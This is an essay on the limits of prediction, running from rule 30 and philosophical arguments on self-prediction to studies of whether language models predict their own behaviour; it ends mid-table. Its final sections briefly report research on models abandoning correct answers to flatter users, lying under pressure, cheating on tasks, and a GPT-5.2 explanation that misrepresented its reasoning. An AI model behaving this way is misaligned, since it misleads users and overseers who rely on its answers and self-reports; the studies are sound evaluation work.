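Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. He reported that the column does not become periodic in the first billion steps. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic,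 but her argument does not work for a single column. Whether the centre column ever repeats is still an open question, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a project page about the problem.

People's failure to find a pattern or a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could calculate a distant digit of π without calculating all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it, although it still takes at least about n steps to calculate the nth digit. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same colour for at least the next million.

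The general claim is also a conjecture. Wolfram wrote that he "strongly" suspected irreducibility in the vast majority of systems that look complex, though he knew of one class of exceptions. The result for rule 110, another simple automaton, is firmer. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so the halting theorem implies that no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

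An observer can still predict a good deal about rule 30. Cells outside a central triangle are always white, and the left side of the pattern settles into regular stripes. Of the first billion cells in the centre column, 500,025,038 are black. Someone who predicted that half would be black would be off by 0.0025 percentage points, but could do little better than guess the colour of any particular cell in the column.

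### Why a good predictor must be complex

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no single simple method can learn every pattern it encounters. In the paper, a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

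For any predictor of binary digits, one can write a program that runs the predictor at every step and outputs the opposite of the predicted digit. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The pattern is simple, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. Since the program is only slightly longer than the predictor, every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

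A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also showed that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can learn them all. He allowed unlimited computing time and data, so faster computers would not remove the limit. Guessing with probabilities doesn't help either, because the contrary program can always output whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability.

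An observer that can predict every possible agent up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. A much simpler observer may be enough to predict one particular agent. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually be right every time on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. Complexity in this sense is also different from intelligence, since a program that prints a stored list of a million coin tosses is far more complex than one that plays perfect noughts and crosses.

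### Frosini's theorem

The Italian mathematician Patrizio Frosini (2009) argued in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory, and therefore unpredictable, to an observer with limited capacity.

Frosini's world is a two-dimensional cellular automaton. At each step, an observer describes the entity and its environment, choosing each description from a finite list. One description of the entity is "absent", and the entity exists for as long as the observer describes it as anything else. Frosini imagines a contest between virtual robots in which a referee program is the observer. The referee might record only a robot's health and how crowded the arena is.

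Frosini defines an entity's intelligence as the number of steps it survives, because psychologists have often treated intelligence as the ability to adapt to change, and survival is a way to measure success at adapting. Survival can also mean staying in a game, so a contestant's score could be the number of puzzles solved. In Frosini's example from the cellular automaton Life, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid until it hits a block and disappears. The glider exists at 15 successive moments, so it survives 14 steps and its intelligence is 14.

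An entity is contradictory if the observer describes both it and its environment in the same way at two different moments, but it behaves differently each time. This depends only on the observer's descriptions, so Ludwig Wittgenstein's rejection of the ideas in his own early book might look contradictory to a casual reader but not to a specialist who could follow his reasons.

Let k be the number of possible pairs of descriptions. Frosini assumes that the environment is deterministic for this observer, meaning that the same pair of descriptions always leads to the same next description of the environment. He also assumes that the entity eventually ceases to exist. Under these assumptions, an entity whose intelligence is greater than k must be contradictory.

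Suppose the referee can describe a robot as healthy, damaged or absent, and the arena as quiet or crowded. Then k is 3 × 2 = 6. The proof for a robot that survives seven steps runs as follows:

1. The referee describes the robot and the arena at eight moments. There are only six possible pairs, so at least one pair must occur twice.
2. Suppose the robot is never contradictory. Each pair then determines the robot's next description. It also determines the arena's, because the environment is deterministic.
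3. Whatever followed the repeated pair the first time must therefore follow it again, and the same series of descriptions must go on repeating forever.
4. The robot would then survive forever. But it does not, so it must have been contradictory at some point.

A more capable observer has longer lists and can follow a longer life without finding a contradiction, but any finite lists will eventually be too short. Frosini attributes this to an intelligent entity's adapting to changes too subtle for the observer to notice. For example, a doctor may give different treatments to two patients who look exactly alike to a visitor.

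### Three experiments

Frosini ran three computer experiments to test whether contradictory behaviour helps. In the first, a player predicts whether each card in a shuffled deck will be higher or lower than the one before. The player must list every guess before the deal and wins only if all of them are right. With ten cards, the best list wins for 50,521 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. With twelve cards, it wins for 2,702,765 of 479,001,600. To win with more orders than that, a player must sometimes use a different list. Frosini counts this as contradictory because the observer sees no difference between the games.

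This sets a limit for players who never change their list, but it does not show that changing it is intelligent. The best list wins about 1.4 per cent of ten-card games, and a player who knows nothing about the next shuffle can't improve on that by switching lists.

In the second experiment, 1,000 individuals each met the same 20 people, and everyone either cooperated or did not. Two cooperators received 2 points each, and two non-cooperators received nothing. When only one side cooperated, that side lost a point and the other gained one. The 20 people kept their randomly assigned stances. The 1,000 individuals also started with random stances, but each had a 3.4 per cent chance of switching before every meeting, so about half of them switched at least once. Frosini ran this 100 times, and in every run the individual with the highest score had switched at least once.

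He had chosen the points so that both stances earned 0.5 per meeting on average. Switching therefore didn't raise the average score, but it made scores vary more. If ten of the 20 people cooperate, everyone who never switches finishes with exactly 10 points, while those who switch can finish anywhere from 0 to 20, depending on luck. With about 500 switchers in each run, the highest and lowest scores will almost certainly both belong to switchers.

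The third experiment simulated people trading shares for a week. Each started with 10,000 units of cash and 10 shares. The share price was always 900, 1,000 or 1,100, and each day's price determined the next day's. In one group of 100, every trader chose trades at random but had to make the same trade whenever the same price returned. Another 100 traded at random without that restriction. Frosini compared the richest trader in each group at the end of the week. In 50 tests, the unrestricted group won 29 times and the restricted group none, which leaves 21 ties.

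The restriction hurts because it stops a trader from buying more shares when she has more money. Suppose the price alternates between 900 and 1,100. On the first day she can buy 11 shares at 900. If she sells all 21 of her shares the next day at 1,100, she has 23,200 and can afford 25 at 900 the day after. Under the restriction, she has to buy 11 again. Buying 25 shares at the price where she earlier bought 11 looks contradictory only to an observer who sees the price but not her bank balance. This supports Frosini's explanation of how sensible behaviour can look inconsistent, although his traders acted at random and not because they had more money.

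### How much the definitions build in

Frosini expected critics to object that a sequoia outlives any human being without being more intelligent. He replied that the model must be suitable, such as one in which a human and the tree compete and the human can easily destroy the tree. He gave a similar answer about a pendulum and a tossed coin, saying that a human observer can imagine stopping or destroying either one and that neither resists.

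These are reasonable answers, but they leave the judgement about intelligence to whoever chooses the model. The proof does not use that judgement. In a deterministic environment, the proof applies to anything that lasts more than k steps and then ends.

The theorem applies even to a light bulb. Suppose an observer checks the bulb once an hour and can describe it only as lit or absent, in a room that always looks the same, so k is 2. If the bulb is lit at 1,000 successive checks and then burns out, its intelligence is 999. It is contradictory because "lit" was followed by "lit" 999 times and by "absent" once. Under Frosini's definition, ceasing to exist counts as a change of behaviour. If only differences between two surviving states counted, the bulb would not be contradictory and the theorem would be false.

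The bulb is also very predictable. An observer who predicts after every check that it will still be lit an hour later is right 999 times out of 1,000. Frosini's conclusion that contradictory entities are unpredictable is true only in the sense that the observer's current descriptions don't always determine what comes next.

Frosini called his result a "trivial consequence" of the principle in the first step of the proof, and presented the model as a subjective proposal. His explanation still describes something common, which is that an agent's behaviour may seem inconsistent when the agent can distinguish situations that look identical to an observer. This does not require much intelligence, since even a cheap light sensor that responds to ultraviolet will seem inconsistent to anyone who cannot see ultraviolet.

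### Predicting particular programs

Programmers often know that their programs will stop. If every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds, they can calculate an upper limit on the running time, which is why engineers use restricted styles to write software that must meet strict deadlines. Automatic tools can also check many programs written without these restrictions. For example, T2 can prove that certain parts of Windows device drivers always finish. This is consistent with the halting theorem because such tools can leave difficult cases undecided.

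A cautious company can use the same approach for its payroll software by rejecting every program that its checker fails to prove safe. Rice's theorem means that it will sometimes reject a program that would never have produced a negative wage, but it can still predict that the programs it accepts will never produce one.

These limits therefore depend on how people write programs and which forecasts they need, not on how intelligent the programs are. Yampolskiy's proof does begin with a difference in intelligence, but the halting theorem would hold even if no program were intelligent. An engineer could make a thermostat very hard to predict by having it turn on the heating whenever the next centre cell of rule 30 is black, but it would control the temperature less well.

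## Whether an agent can foresee its own decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) recalls that for years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order half a plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice.

An observer could predict Lloyd's order, but Lloyd could not while he was still choosing. One possible explanation is that she had information that he lacked or ignored. Another is that predicting oneself takes more computation than predicting someone else. Or perhaps deciding interferes with forecasting, however much a person knows and however fast they think.

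### A forecast the agent would be wrong to believe

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued that an observer's forecast can be correct even though the agent would be wrong to accept it. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) supposes that a super-scientist can read the state of someone's brain and calculate what it will do next. If he shows her a description of the part that controls breathing, the excitement of reading it may change her breathing, but he can allow for that and write a description that will be accurate once she has read it. He can't do the same for the part of the brain that will store the description. Believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date, so it is accurate only as long as he keeps it to himself.

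MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, applies this to a choice between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If the brain is deterministic, an observer who stays silent could in principle forecast the choice. But if he announces his forecast, he has to allow for the effect of announcing it, then for the effect of announcing the corrected forecast, and so on without end. MacKay thought this separates voluntary actions from involuntary ones. A person who is told that they are about to sneeze can't prove the forecast wrong if the sneeze is far enough along.

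However, the corrections sometimes settle on a final value. The philosopher Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) discusses Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast even though publication changes how people vote. Suppose a candidate would get 72 per cent of the vote if the forecast were zero, and loses one point for every five points in the published forecast. A forecast of 72 per cent would produce a vote of 57.6, a forecast of 57.6 would produce 60.5, and one of 60.5 would produce 59.9. The corrections settle at 60, so a pollster who publishes 60 will be right.

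A choice between two dishes leaves no room for small corrections. But there are only four ways in which a person can respond to an announced forecast:

| If told "porridge" | If told "prunes" | Which announcement comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Eats porridge | Eats porridge | "Porridge" |
| Eats prunes | Eats prunes | "Prunes" |
| Eats porridge | Eats prunes | Either |
| Eats prunes | Eats porridge | Neither |

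MacKay's argument works best for the contrary person in the last row. It also works for the obliging person in the third, as Tinker explains in a defence of MacKay. An observer can give the obliging person a forecast that will be correct if she believes it. But her disbelief could make it false, so she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, and the forecast has no "unconditional claim" to her assent.

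MacKay's argument fails for people who eat porridge whatever anyone tells them. They would be right to believe a forecast that they will eat porridge and wrong to disbelieve it. The forecast would be correct even if, as MacKay could reply, they have the power to defy it, because they never use that power. His argument is therefore stronger for complete descriptions of a brain than for forecasts of what someone will eat for breakfast.

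### Popper on machines that predict themselves

MacKay credited the basic point about endless corrections to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had argued in 1950 that a machine cannot fully predict itself. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes two obstacles that Popper saw, one physical and one logical. The physical obstacle is that the machine is part of what it has to predict, and it changes as it calculates. A clerk who must list every piece of writing in the office, including the list itself, has the same problem, because each line he writes is another line to record.

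Popper based the logical obstacle on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with rules a machine could check, cannot prove some true statements. Popper argued that a predicting machine likewise cannot answer some questions about its own future.

Both obstacles still allow partial self-prediction. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory generally needs all 1,000 to store a full forecast of its memory at noon, which leaves no space for the program that makes the forecast. But predicting one of those bits may be easy. For example, a computer that runs a backup at two o'clock every morning can correctly report that it will run one tonight.

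According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper also claimed that nobody within the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. This is plausible, because anyone who could state next year's new theory in full today would already have it. Takács adds that Popper took the limits on self-prediction to show that the universe is not deterministic, even under the laws of classical physics. That does not follow, because a machine's present state can fix its next one even if the machine cannot work out what that state will be. Scriven was more careful, and thought that his own argument refuted only the idea that whatever is determined must be predictable, not determinism itself.

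### A device that does the opposite

A counterpredictive device does the opposite of any forecast shown to it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) gives the example of a box with two lights that flashes red when it is fed the forecast "green" and green when it is fed "red". A program of a few lines can do the same.

The box falsifies only the forecasts that people type into it, and is otherwise easy to predict. A bystander who sees a woman type "green" knows that the red light will flash. The woman knows this too, and if she writes "red" on a piece of paper before she types, her written forecast will be correct even though the typed one is false.

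Scriven thought that a clever person could go further and also defeat forecasts that the observer keeps secret. He considered someone who cares more about surprising the observer than about which option they get. Suppose that you value coffee at 10 and tea at 7, and that doing something the observer didn't predict is worth another 5. If the forecast is coffee, tea is worth 12 to you and coffee only 10, so you order tea. If surprise were worth only 2, tea would come to 9 and you would let the forecast stand. So the value of surprise has to exceed the difference between the best and the worst option. Scriven's argument then runs as follows:

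1. Suppose that the observer's information implies that you will order coffee.
2. You know what information the observer has, and you have time to work out what it implies.
3. You therefore know that the forecast is coffee, and you order tea.
4. The forecast is false, so either some of the observer's information was false or it never implied that you would order coffee.

Scriven concluded that an observer with only true information cannot reach any forecast of your choice, even a secret one. Reversing the forecast at the last moment would not help, because you would work out the reversal too. A third person who knows something you don't could still predict your order. If there are only two drinks and two observers forecast different ones, you can't prove both wrong. With n options, you can prove wrong at most n − 1 observers whose forecasts all differ.

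One objection is that you could not defy a forecast by someone who knew everything about you. Scriven proposed an experiment to answer this. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024, so Scriven would almost certainly have defied at least one forecast that the psychologist would have made. He admitted that the feat is fairly trivial, since it requires only learning to do B on hearing "you will do A", and the reverse.

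### Who can finish the calculation

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's argument, which assumes that both people can finish their calculations. The predictor has to follow the avoider's reasoning, which includes the avoider's attempt to reproduce the predictor's reasoning. So the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other can do.

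Suppose the predictor and the avoider must each calculate for an hour longer than the other to finish. If the predictor has ten hours, the avoider needs eleven, but then the predictor would need twelve, so no pair of times is enough for both. If the predictor has more time, she completes a correct forecast and the avoider never learns what it is. If the avoider has more time, the predictor has to guess.

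This is easy to miss because the statement that both the predictor and the avoider can do enough calculation is ambiguous. Whatever number you write down, I can write down a larger one, and you can do the same to me, but we can't both have the larger number. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider who escapes, but they deny that Scriven has shown that a single avoider could escape every predictor. An avoider with no limit on its calculation might do so, but if the predictor had no limit either, both might calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

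Their objection succeeds against Scriven's claim about secret forecasts, but it does not affect the box with two lights, because the box has nothing to work out once someone has told it the forecast. Ismael therefore sets computing speed aside. A predictor may have as much time and computing power as she likes, but she can't correctly predict what the box will do if she must tell it her forecast before it acts.

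This looks like a problem for determinism, because if the past fixes everything the box will do, someone who knew the past completely should be able to predict it. Ismael replies that no influence travels faster than light, so nobody on Earth can know about a flare that is leaving the Sun now, although it may affect events here in about eight minutes. Her other reply is that the forecast is itself one of the causes of what the box does. This second point matters more here, because forecasts of the box fail even when the forecasters know everything relevant about it and no solar flare interferes.

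Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that there was never a paradox. In one of his examples, you must indicate whether an empty square on a sheet of paper will be filled in a few seconds' time. To indicate "empty" you have to fill the square with your pencil, and to indicate "filled" you have to leave it alone. You cannot answer correctly, however much you know about the square, because giving an answer makes that answer false. Rummens and Cuypers similarly distinguish a predictor inside the universe from one outside it, who has no contact with the device and could therefore forecast what it will do.

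### Lloyd's theorems

Lloyd tries to explain why people can't foresee their own decisions even when they aren't trying to be contrary. He treats a decider as a program that receives a description of a problem and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any physical decision, including a dog's choice between fighting and fleeing.

Lloyd's first result follows from the halting theorem, because a method that could always predict whether and how a given decider will answer a given problem could also determine whether any program stops. Lloyd adapts Abraham Lincoln's remark about fooling people to say that you can predict some deciders all of the time and all deciders some of the time, but not every decision. The limit remains even if mistakes are allowed, because any given method will still fail on some share of cases, though better methods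 can reduce that share.

But real decisions have deadlines. If the dog hasn't fled by a certain moment, it has to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a maximum number of steps and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. Every decision can now be found by running the decider until it answers or reaches the limit, so the halting theorem no longer applies. But no general method can find every decision within that same limit, for much the same reason as with the programs that had a one-minute deadline.

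Number all the possible deciders and all the problems, and put each decider's answers in a row. The top corner of this endless table might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |

The answers in bold form the diagonal, where each decider meets the problem with its own number. The argument, which Lloyd adapts from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, uses the diagonal like this:

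1. Suppose that a program F can work out any entry in the table within the time limit.
2. Build a decider G that, when given problem k, uses F to find decider k's answer to problem k and then gives the opposite answer. Here its answers would begin no, yes, no, yes.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so G also keeps within the limit. It must therefore have a row of its own somewhere in the table. Call its number g.
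4. Give G problem g. F works out the entry in row g and column g, which is G's own answer, and G then gives the opposite. The entry would have to be both yes and no.
5. So F cannot exist, and any general method must sometimes take longer than the limit.

(A full proof has to allow for the few extra steps that G uses. Lloyd calls his version a sketch.)

G is a counterpredictive device that calculates the forecast for itself, like Scriven's avoider. As Lewis and Richardson's objection would suggest, a predictor with more time can predict what G does. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that roughly T² steps are enough to work out the answers that G was supposed to give within T steps. If T is a million, that is about a trillion steps.

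The proof holds whether F belongs to the agent or to someone else, so the limit applies to observers too. Again, a fast enough computer could avoid it: ignoring constant factors, one more than a million times faster than the decider could do the trillion steps before the decider finished its million. Lloyd accepts that a computer might one day simulate a brain faster than the brain works, and that a neuroscientist might know someone's decision before that person does.

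The theorem also covers only prediction methods that work for every decider. A program that counts to a billion and then answers yes to everything takes a long time to decide, but anyone who has read its code can predict the answer immediately. Similarly, Lloyd's wife knew what he would have for lunch without studying the menu. Lloyd therefore overstates his result when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did.

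Lloyd also considers deciders that can simulate other deciders and themselves. By the same reasoning, such a decider cannot always answer questions about its own future decisions in the time it takes to make them. He infers that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, and that this is why people feel free.

Ismael finds this explanation peculiar. Even if you could calculate extremely quickly what you were about to do, you could still read the result and do something else, so she thinks slow computation isn't why you can't know in advance. Her objection is convincing for someone who learns the forecast and is willing to act against it. Lloyd's theorem also shows that some forecasts won't be ready in time, whatever the agent would have done with them.

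### Lloyd's test for free will

Lloyd proposes four questions that a decider should ask itself:

- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
- Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe they have free will. The test does not establish whether this belief is true or whether the decider is conscious. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, but is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system meets all the criteria, because it allocates memory to other programs and to itself, and must run its procedures to determine what it will decide.

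A trivial program could print the right four answers, but Lloyd isn't worried about cheating, since only the decider has any use for the result. The last question is a bigger problem, because Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, while his theorem shows only that they can't predict every decision they make. Someone who has ordered the same lunch for years and noticed the pattern can honestly say they can predict what they will order.

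### Giving probabilities to your own options

Most forecasts are less than certain, and philosophers disagree about whether you can give even a probability to an option while you are still deciding whether to take it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that you can't do so coherently. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Alan Hájek and others reply that people can have such probabilities and often do.

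Suppose you are offered a job in another city and are still deciding whether to take it. A friend who has watched you accept 19 of the last 20 opportunities like it is 95 per cent sure you will accept.

An argument for Levi and Spohn's side uses bets, which philosophers often treat as a measure of belief. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if you take the job. Your friend should be willing to pay up to £95 for it. If you find the job and your present life about equally attractive, you should be willing to pay £99, because you can then take the job and collect the money. For the same reason, you should be willing to pay £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if you turn the job down. Read as probabilities, your two prices add up to 198 per cent. So they do not measure how likely you think you are to take the job, and on this view you do not assign a probability to taking it at all.

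Critics can reply that bets are a bad measure here. A goalkeeper could also make money by betting that he will let in a goal, yet he surely has an opinion about how likely that is when he is trying his best.

Levi also argued that if you know what you value and are certain that you will choose rationally, you must give a probability of zero to any option that is worse than another. Since you are then certain that you won't choose it, you have nothing left to deliberate about. This is a good argument about a perfectly rational agent that is certain of its own rationality. But you are not perfectly rational or certain that you will choose rationally, and you haven't finished working out which option is better. If you give a probability of 95 per cent to choosing one of two options, both are still open to you.

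Spohn's stronger point is that you don't need the probability that you will make a choice in order to make it. Suppose that the job has a 70 per cent chance of going well, which you value at 100, and a 30 per cent chance of going badly, which you value at 20. Taking it is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If staying where you are is worth 70, you should take the job. The chance that you will take it isn't part of the calculation, because being likely to accept the job is not one of its advantages. Your friend's confidence may be evidence about the job's merits, for instance that you have usually enjoyed such moves, but that evidence would change the 70 per cent or the 100.

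The probability that you will take the job can still matter for other decisions. Suppose your landlord wants to know tonight whether you will renew your lease, but the employer can wait a week. If you renew and then move, you lose £2,000. If you don't renew and then stay, finding another flat costs you £6,000. At your friend's estimate of 95 per cent, renewing has an expected cost of £1,900 and not renewing only £300, so not renewing is the better choice. Renewing would be better if the probability were below 75 per cent, so you need some estimate of whether you will take the job to decide about the lease.

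Levi could accept this calculation, because he objected only to probabilities for the options you are choosing between now, and tonight you can treat next week's choice as a future event. He could add that you might decide about the job tonight, which would make the forecast unnecessary. The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogan suggests. Hájek's side is right that a probability for your own choice can be coherent and useful, though you should not use it as a reason for the choice, as Levi and Spohn argue.

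Whether you should adopt your friend's figure depends partly on what each of you knows. Your record is evidence for you as much as for her, and people tend to overlook their own habits, but you may know that the salary is lower than she thinks. Once you have told each other everything, you might both say 95 per cent. She then has to wait to find out whether the forecast is right. You can't find out by waiting because, as Ismael observes, waiting doesn't generally produce the decision that would test it.

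Ismael describes a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. If someone asks a computer what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays is correct. Similarly, whatever you decide, you are right that you decided it, although you may not carry it out. She concludes that your decisions affect your forecasts but are not constrained by them. If you conclude tonight that the job is a bad idea, your own probability of taking it should drop from 95 per cent to almost zero, despite your 19 earlier acceptances, but your friend should keep her estimate at 95 per cent until she hears what you decided.

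The difference between you and your friend would remain even if you had the same information and equally fast minds. Either of you can have the better information, as Lloyd's lunches show, and the computational limits apply to observers as well as agents. The difference remains because your conclusion about what to do helps bring about the event that your friend is only forecasting.

This asymmetry lasts only while you are deciding. If someone asks whether you would accept a similar offer in five years, you and your friend are both forecasting from evidence. You may know more about your hopes, and she may remember more accurately what you did last time, so only a record of both your forecasts could show who predicts your choices better.

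## Whether language models predict themselves better than others can

Hardly anyone records predictions of their own choices, let alone their friends' predictions of those choices. Researchers can collect thousands of such records for language models. They ask a model what it would do in some situation, put it in that situation, and compare its answer with what it does.

In the standard test, one model predicts its own behaviour, and a second model, trained on the same evidence, predicts the first model's behaviour. If the first does better, researchers credit it with privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. They need the second model because anyone can predict some behaviour, such as a chatbot naming Paris as the capital of France, so accurate self-prediction alone is weak evidence of privileged access.

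### The second character of an answer

*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers recorded a model's answers to many prompts, then asked it hypothetical questions about properties of its answers, such as what the second character of its output would be if it received a given prompt. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same examples. On new questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. A shortage of training examples does not seem to explain the gap, because the accuracy of the model predicting the other had levelled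 off as the researchers added examples.

In another experiment, the team further trained a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, so that its behaviour changed. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

The advantage did not extend to harder questions. The models failed to predict features of long outputs. In predicting whether a user's opinion would sway a model's answer, the model itself was right 74.5 per cent of the time and the outsider 76.5 per cent.

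A sceptic commenting on the team's online post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, suggested that the trained models had only learned to rephrase the question. A model would drop the part about itself and work out "What is the third letter of the answer?" A member of the team replied that doing this correctly, on questions where other models would answer differently, already suggests a minimal kind of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model which simulates its own answer has privileged access, but deny that this amounts to monitoring its own states. Even if the sceptic is right, a model that works out its answer and reads off the third letter has predicted itself, much as an observer can predict a program by running a copy.

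### A model most resembles itself

A simpler explanation for the gap between Llama and GPT-4o is that each model works out its own answer to the prompt and assumes that Llama would give the same one. Llama would then predict best, because no other model's answers are as close to its own. A very similar model would do almost as well without any access to Llama's internal states. The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't rule this out, since a retrained model using this method would predict its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

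Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested whether a model has an advantage over nearly identical models in predicting itself. They used 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. In one experiment, they measured how much more probable one sentence was than another under each model, using pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

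A model's stated preferences predicted another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their stated preferences or their probabilities, but the two methods agreed only weakly on which items a model got right or wrong.

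Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves, so their results do not directly refute Binder and colleagues. They do show that comparing a model's self-predictions with those of a model as different as GPT-4o cannot settle whether models predict themselves better than others can. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts both sets of results. In his reading, a model predicts itself better because it has access to its own learned concepts, but the experiments do not show explicit awareness of how it processes them. If so, a forecaster benefits from resembling the model, but anyone with a copy of the model has the same advantage.

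### Explanations that help someone else predict

A study from February 2026 found an advantage without training the models for the test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and chest pain, and asked for a decision, such as whether the patient had heart disease, with an explanation. Five other models then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

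score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help in this way, whichever model wrote it, the team replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. Scores fell in all five families tested, by 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 up to 4.3 points for GPT-5. Seeing their own written reasoning might have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models produce none and still had an advantage.

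The advantage is consistent but small. GPT-5's own explanations scored 35.9 per cent and outsiders' explanations 31.7, so the outsiders' explanations gave nearly nine-tenths as much benefit. If predictors start at 70 per cent accuracy, the difference means about 1.3 more correct predictions in every hundred. The objection about resemblance also applies fully, because the team deliberately chose outsiders from other model families. Those outsiders also saw only a question and one answer.

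Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that with equal numbers it would take no active measures. But when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

### An outsider with the same training

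Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave the outsider much more evidence in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it. In 26 of 30 runs, for instance, Gemma 3 gave 2 to 9 as the range of numbers a piece of code would produce, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After the team renamed two variables in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs.

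The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a yes-or-no task, in which a model must predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, then did the same with examples about Llama. On more than a thousand new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had none of this training and saw only the conversation, was at least about as good as any of the trained models.

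Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models. Li's task was narrower. The prompt included a hint, such as a suggested answer, and the model predicted whether it would answer differently without the hint. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage on a task of this kind. Or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private information, and more varied behaviour may require more examples than Karvonen's team had.

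### General tendencies

Developers usually care more about how a model tends to behave, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong, than about the second character of an answer. In September, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions of such behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*, using twelve models and counting three of them twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Nine sets of tests covered flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and other behaviour. To test flattery, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates.

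They scored the forecasts by correlation, where 1 means that the forecasts rise and fall exactly with the behaviour and 0 means that they are unrelated to it:

| What the models saw | The model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
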